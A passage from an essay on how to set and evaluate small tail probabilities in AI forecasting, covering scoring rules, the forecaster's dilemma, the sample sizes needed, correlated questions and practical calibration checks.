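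The weakest part of the method is the probability of the event if the argument fails. In the example, replacing 10% with 1% lowers the answer to 0.1%, and replacing it with 50% raises it to 2.5%. This is the catch-all problem again, because knowing that the argument is wrong somehow isn't enough to know what is true instead. A base rate that doesn't depend on the argument is probably the best substitute. Someone whose argument rules out a jump in a technology could use the frequency of jumps in similar technologies.

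### A minimum for everything

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically true or false. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Giving every event a minimum probability, such as 1%, would avoid these difficulties, but it goes further than Lindley did. He would allow a probability as small as one in a million, and he didn't propose the same minimum for everything.

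A fixed minimum probability fails when a forecaster applies it to many mutually exclusive events. Suppose a forecaster is predicting the year in which AI will first reach some milestone. Giving each of the next 200 years at least 1% makes the total at least 200%, which is impossible. Using months instead of years would make that total twelve times larger. The minimum has the same fault as Laplace's rule with very short trials, because the answer depends on how finely the forecaster divides the possibilities.

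Very low probabilities are sometimes correct. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has a one in a million chance of winning. Allowing for model error changes this estimate little. Even if there is a 5% chance that someone has rigged the draw, a ticket holder with no idea which ticket the rigging favours should still put their chance of winning at one in a million.

A forecaster can instead assign a fixed probability to a whole group of outcomes and divide it among them. For example, reserving 5% for all the years more than a century away gives each year a small share without pushing the total above 100%. The group's probability can come from a base rate or from the chance of model error, and it stays the same however finely the group is divided.

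### One named surprise and any surprise

If events don't exclude each other, the chance of at least one happening is not the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster lists 50 independent AI developments that could happen next year, each with a 2% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance of at least one. The forecaster should therefore expect something on the list to happen, even though any particular development would be a surprise.

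Developments in AI often share a cause, so surprises come in clusters. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a general acceleration, in which each of the 50 developments has an 11% chance of happening, and that otherwise each has a 1% chance. Each still has a 2% chance overall. Compared with independent developments, the chance of at least one falls from 64% to 46%, but the chance of five or more rises from 0.3% to 6.6%.

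A government that considers each of the 50 developments separately might reasonably prepare for none of them, since each is so unlikely. It would then be unprepared, even though there is about an even chance that at least one will occur. Money it can spend on any emergency, or staff who can move quickly to a new problem, would be useful whichever development occurs.

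## How can anyone tell whether tail probabilities are good?

Checking whether events given a 1% probability happen 1% of the time takes hundreds of independent questions, and AI forecasters have far fewer. The most common score barely distinguishes one small probability from another, and lists of surprises make even good forecasters look bad. The record so far is fairly good evidence that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but much weaker evidence that they underrate extreme outcomes in general.

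### Two scores

Suppose Omar gives some development a 0.05% chance, as Claude did for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Ruth gives it 2%. If it happens, both will be badly surprised, but Ruth's probability was 40 times Omar's. How much this helps her record depends on the scoring rule.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

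| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.05% | 0.999 | 0.0000003 | 7.6 | 0.0005 |

Statisticians call both scores proper because forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they really believe. But the Brier score gives them little reason to work out a small probability carefully. A mistake worsens the score, on average, by the square of its size. If 2% is correct, saying 0.05% worsens the score by about 0.0004 per question, the same as saying 55% when 57% is correct. For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports average Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gap about 50 times as large. Someone who wants to win a tournament would do better to spend the time on close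 questions.

Under the logarithmic score, the same mistake about a rare event loses a forecaster 0.054 points on average, 67 times as much as the mistake about the close question. The drawback is that one surprise can outweigh a long record. Suppose that on 99 other questions Omar gives 80% to whatever happens and Ruth gives 78%. Omar leads by 2.5 points on those questions but loses 3.7 points when the surprise comes, so Ruth finishes ahead. Under the Brier score, Omar would still win easily.

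Both results are calculated correctly. The gap of 3.7 is the logarithm of 40, the factor by which the event favours Ruth's forecast over Omar's. Each similar question on which nothing happens favours Omar's forecast by a factor of only 1.02, so it would take 187 of them to cancel one surprise. A short record is a poor guide because it contains either no surprise or one, and the ranking depends on which.

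A forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance gets an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring if it happens. Organisers can avoid this by treating every probability below, say, 0.1% as 0.1%, but then forecasts of 0.05% and one in a billion get the same score.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually judge forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court cleared them in 2015. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show why judging forecasts only after such events is unfair, even with a good scoring method.

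A simulation compared forecasters on 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance came from something a forecaster could know in advance, and the rest was chance. The perfect forecaster used that knowledge correctly. Another forecaster lacked it and always gave the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows their average logarithmic scores.

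| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| No information | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes averaged about 2.1. The perfect forecaster predicted about 0.7 for them on average, because they were high mostly due to luck that nobody could foresee. The extremist predicted about 3.2, which was closer.

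The effect also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011, using a score where lower is better. For the current quarter, a model that let volatility change over time scored 0.83 and the simplest model scored 1.04. When they counted only the worst tenth of quarters, the simplest model seemed better, scoring 1.63 against 2.02. They also cite Denrell and Fang, who studied economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey and found that those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

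Reviewing forecasts only after extreme events rewards forecasters for exaggerating the chance of those events. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that reviews its sales forecasts only when strawberries sell out by midday. A forecaster there does best by exaggerating the chance of very high demand, since nobody will check the forecast on an ordinary day.

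Lists of AI surprises have the same weakness. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 500 developments. About ten will happen, and the forecaster will look bad on a list of only those ten. Someone who gave all 500 a 50% chance would look much better on that list, with a logarithmic score of 0.7 instead of 3.9, where lower is better, but their average score over all 500 would be seven times worse than the calibrated forecaster's. Lists of failed hype have the opposite bias, because they favour people who always predict that nothing will happen.

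Todd's review of 18 months of AI forecasts includes some that held up, but Alexander cites it as "a long list of other failures". Anyone who remembers only the failures is choosing cases by their outcome. The misses look smaller in the AI Digest survey, whose organisers set the questions before 2025 began.

The remedy is to choose the questions in advance and score all of them. Scorers can safely group questions by the forecaster's stated probability, for example by counting how many of the events given a 1% to 5% chance happened, but not by outcome. Even a fixed set of questions can be lopsided if it covers only spectacular progress, so it should also include stalls and disappointments.

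Some proper scores give more weight to extreme outcomes without discarding the other cases. One adds up the Brier scores for every threshold above a chosen level. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster came first again on this score, but only narrowly, with 0.018 against 0.019 for the forecaster with no information. The extremist scored 0.575.

However, Lerch and colleagues found that these weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecast. They can also favour the worse forecast. If no outcome in the record passes the threshold, the best score goes to whoever gave that region the least probability, so forecasters with thin tails will lead until an outcome does pass it.

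### Why average scores can't establish the shape of a tail

More data would help with all this, but Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that two forecasts can have almost identical average scores under any proper scoring rule but completely different tails.

The proof uses a mixture distribution. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution, but a forecaster states a mixture of 99.9% normal and 0.1% Cauchy. The mixture's curve is everywhere at least 99.9% as high as the normal curve, so the forecaster's average logarithmic score is at most 0.001 worse than if they had stated the normal distribution. But the mixture puts the chance of an error beyond ten standard deviations at about 1 in 16,000, when the true chance is practically zero. Shrinking the Cauchy's share brings the scores arbitrarily close together, but the far tail remains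 a power law because a mixture's tail is as fat as that of its fattest-tailed component.

The opposite mistake, stating a normal distribution when errors follow the mixture, is more dangerous. The forecaster's logarithmic score will eventually become much worse, but only after an extreme error has happened. Under the mixture, 1,000 independent questions have only a 6% chance of producing an error beyond ten standard deviations.

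This result is about the limiting shape of the tail, which few planners need to know. Brehmer and Strokorb note that a high percentile, such as the 99th, is less extreme and easier to test. But they warn that samples may be too small in practice, even when a suitable score exists. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses proper scores to compare AI models, lists both problems among its limitations.

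### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a forecaster gives each of many events a 1% chance, and we suspect the true figure is 3%. Over 50 independent questions, we would expect an average of 0.5 events if the true figure is 1% and 1.5 if it is 3%. The chance of seeing exactly one is 31% in the first case and 34% in the second, so one surprise hardly helps us decide between them. Seeing none is more informative, but it is only 2.8 times as likely if the true figure is 1% as if it is 3%.

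A reasonable test of whether an event's true probability is 1% or 3% needs 262 questions. We would conclude that it is 3% if at least six of the events happened. This rule gives the wrong answer 5% of the time if the true probability is 1%, and 20% of the time if it is 3%. Cutting those error rates to 1% and 5% would take roughly 700 questions. Rarer events need proportionally more questions, so distinguishing 0.1% from 0.3% takes about 2,600 even with the original error rates.

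Records that long do exist for forecasting in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. By contrast, only four of the 2022 tournament's questions about AI's abilities had been settled by mid-2025.

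### Twenty misses may be three

The figures above assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI seldom are. One better training method can raise the scores on twenty benchmarks at once. If any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, the average result is only as reliable as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With twenty questions and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to three.

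Suppose the forecasts are unbiased and all twenty results are higher than the median forecast. The chance of this would be about one in a million if the questions were independent, but one in eight if they amounted to only three independent observations.

Even very small correlations between questions matter when the events are rare and there are many questions. With a correlation of just 0.02, the 262 questions give only about as much information as 42 independent ones. Writing more questions about the same year of AI progress adds much less than it seems to. A forecaster needs results from different years and about developments with different causes.

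Dependence between forecasts can exaggerate success as well as failure. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with the best records on AI earned them mostly by extrapolating technical trends that others found too strange to believe. The example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024 but was mostly wrong about politics and culture. A dozen correct technical forecasts may all follow from one correct judgment that the trends would continue. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more from now on, so such a record may be a poor guide to future accuracy.

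### Do AI forecasters underrate tails?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the methods that work in other fields seem to fail there. He says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Some of the misses come from question sets that organisers fixed in advance, including the 2022 tournament's, so the forecaster's dilemma can't explain them all.

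On the other reading, there have been very few separate surprises. Suppose we want to know whether AI developments that forecasters give a 7% chance really happen 21% of the time. Each independent surprise favours the higher figure by a factor of 3, so six would favour it by a factor of 729. If the six share one cause, the factor is about 3, and seven independent questions on which the development didn't happen would cancel it. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem.

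Research on other subjects suggests that people usually make the opposite error and give rare events too much probability. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews studies that found this. One cause is that a forecast can't go below zero. If the right answer is 1%, a careless forecaster can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by 10 or 20, so the average forecast is above 1%. Taleb doubts that these studies apply to real dangers. People asked about floods or botulism may be allowing for how bad the event could be as well as how likely it is.

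The two bodies of evidence are compatible if AI forecasters mainly err by centring their forecasts on progress that is too slow, which would make them give too little probability to fast outcomes and too much to stalls. In nearly all the large misses on AI benchmarks, progress was faster than forecast.

That is not conclusive, because a shared cause would push all the outcomes in any one year to the same side even if the forecasts were centred correctly. If we treat each of five years as one independent observation, unbiased forecasters would miss in the same direction every year one time in 16. Wrong centres are therefore the more likely explanation, but the forecasts could easily be too narrow as well, and the record is too short to rule that out.

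### Checks that forecasters can use now

A coverage plot, which compares actual coverage with stated probability, should show misses above and below the intervals separately and include a margin for luck. Out of 40 outcomes, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals should contain 36 on average, but they will contain 32 or fewer about 4% of the time, and more often if the questions are related. Asterisk's finding that AI researchers' 90% intervals had missed only once is encouraging, but it doesn't test their 99% intervals.

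Tail forecasts can be tested only if forecasters record extreme percentiles before the outcome is known. LEAP's usual percentiles, the 25th, 50th and 75th, give little information about the ends of a distribution, so adding the 5th and 95th would help. The usual scoring rule penalizes a 95th-percentile forecast by 0.95 for each unit the outcome is above it and 0.05 for each unit the outcome is below it. If Ruth's 95th percentile for a benchmark is 70, her penalty is 9.5 for a score of 80 and 1 for a score of 50. She could avoid the large penalty by always saying 100, but then her penalty for a score of 50 would be 2.5.

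A panel can make its forecasts less dependent on one another by asking about different kinds of outcome. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, to assist with 18% of working hours, and to be a daily companion for 15% of adults. These three figures depend partly on power stations, employers and social habits, so they should provide more independent evidence than three benchmarks would.

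Comparing a forecast with a simple extrapolation of the trend can help explain a miss. If the extrapolation was right and the forecaster was wrong, better use of public data would have prevented the surprise. This seems to have happened with the AI Digest survey's miss on Cybench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some respondents simply argued that the test would be hard, without extending the existing trend. If the extrapolation also missed, progress may have jumped or sped up. The comparison is fairest when the extrapolation has its own range, so that both forecasts can be scored as distributions.

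None of these checks can settle whether someone is right about an event as rare as human extinction, and people's answers can change enormously depending on how the question is asked. After the 2022 tournament, its organisers asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. They later showed people from the same group examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which had the larger effect.

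AI models may be more consistent than people. Human estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an AI-related catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050, while Dario Amodei has put the chance of human extinction from AI within a few decades at 25%. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the probability of catastrophes. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own research every week and gives forecasts for many dates and levels of severity. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

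With so many related forecasts, anyone can check whether they are consistent. For example, a disaster can't be more likely by 2030 than by 2050. If a model gives a catastrophe a 1% chance under fast progress and 0.2% otherwise, and gives fast progress a 25% chance, its overall figure should be 0.4%. But a forecaster can pass such tests and still be wrong by a factor of ten, and several models trained on similar text may all make the same mistake.

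Researchers can get around the shortage of rare events by testing forecasters on games. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can replay a game from the same position as often as they like and see the distribution of outcomes. The institute is using this to study conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if a player made a different choice, but the same method would work for tail probabilities. With 10,000 replays, researchers could measure the frequency of a 1% event to within about 0.2 percentage points. The main limitation is that a game has fixed rules, so it can't test how well a forecaster allows for causes that nobody has thought of.
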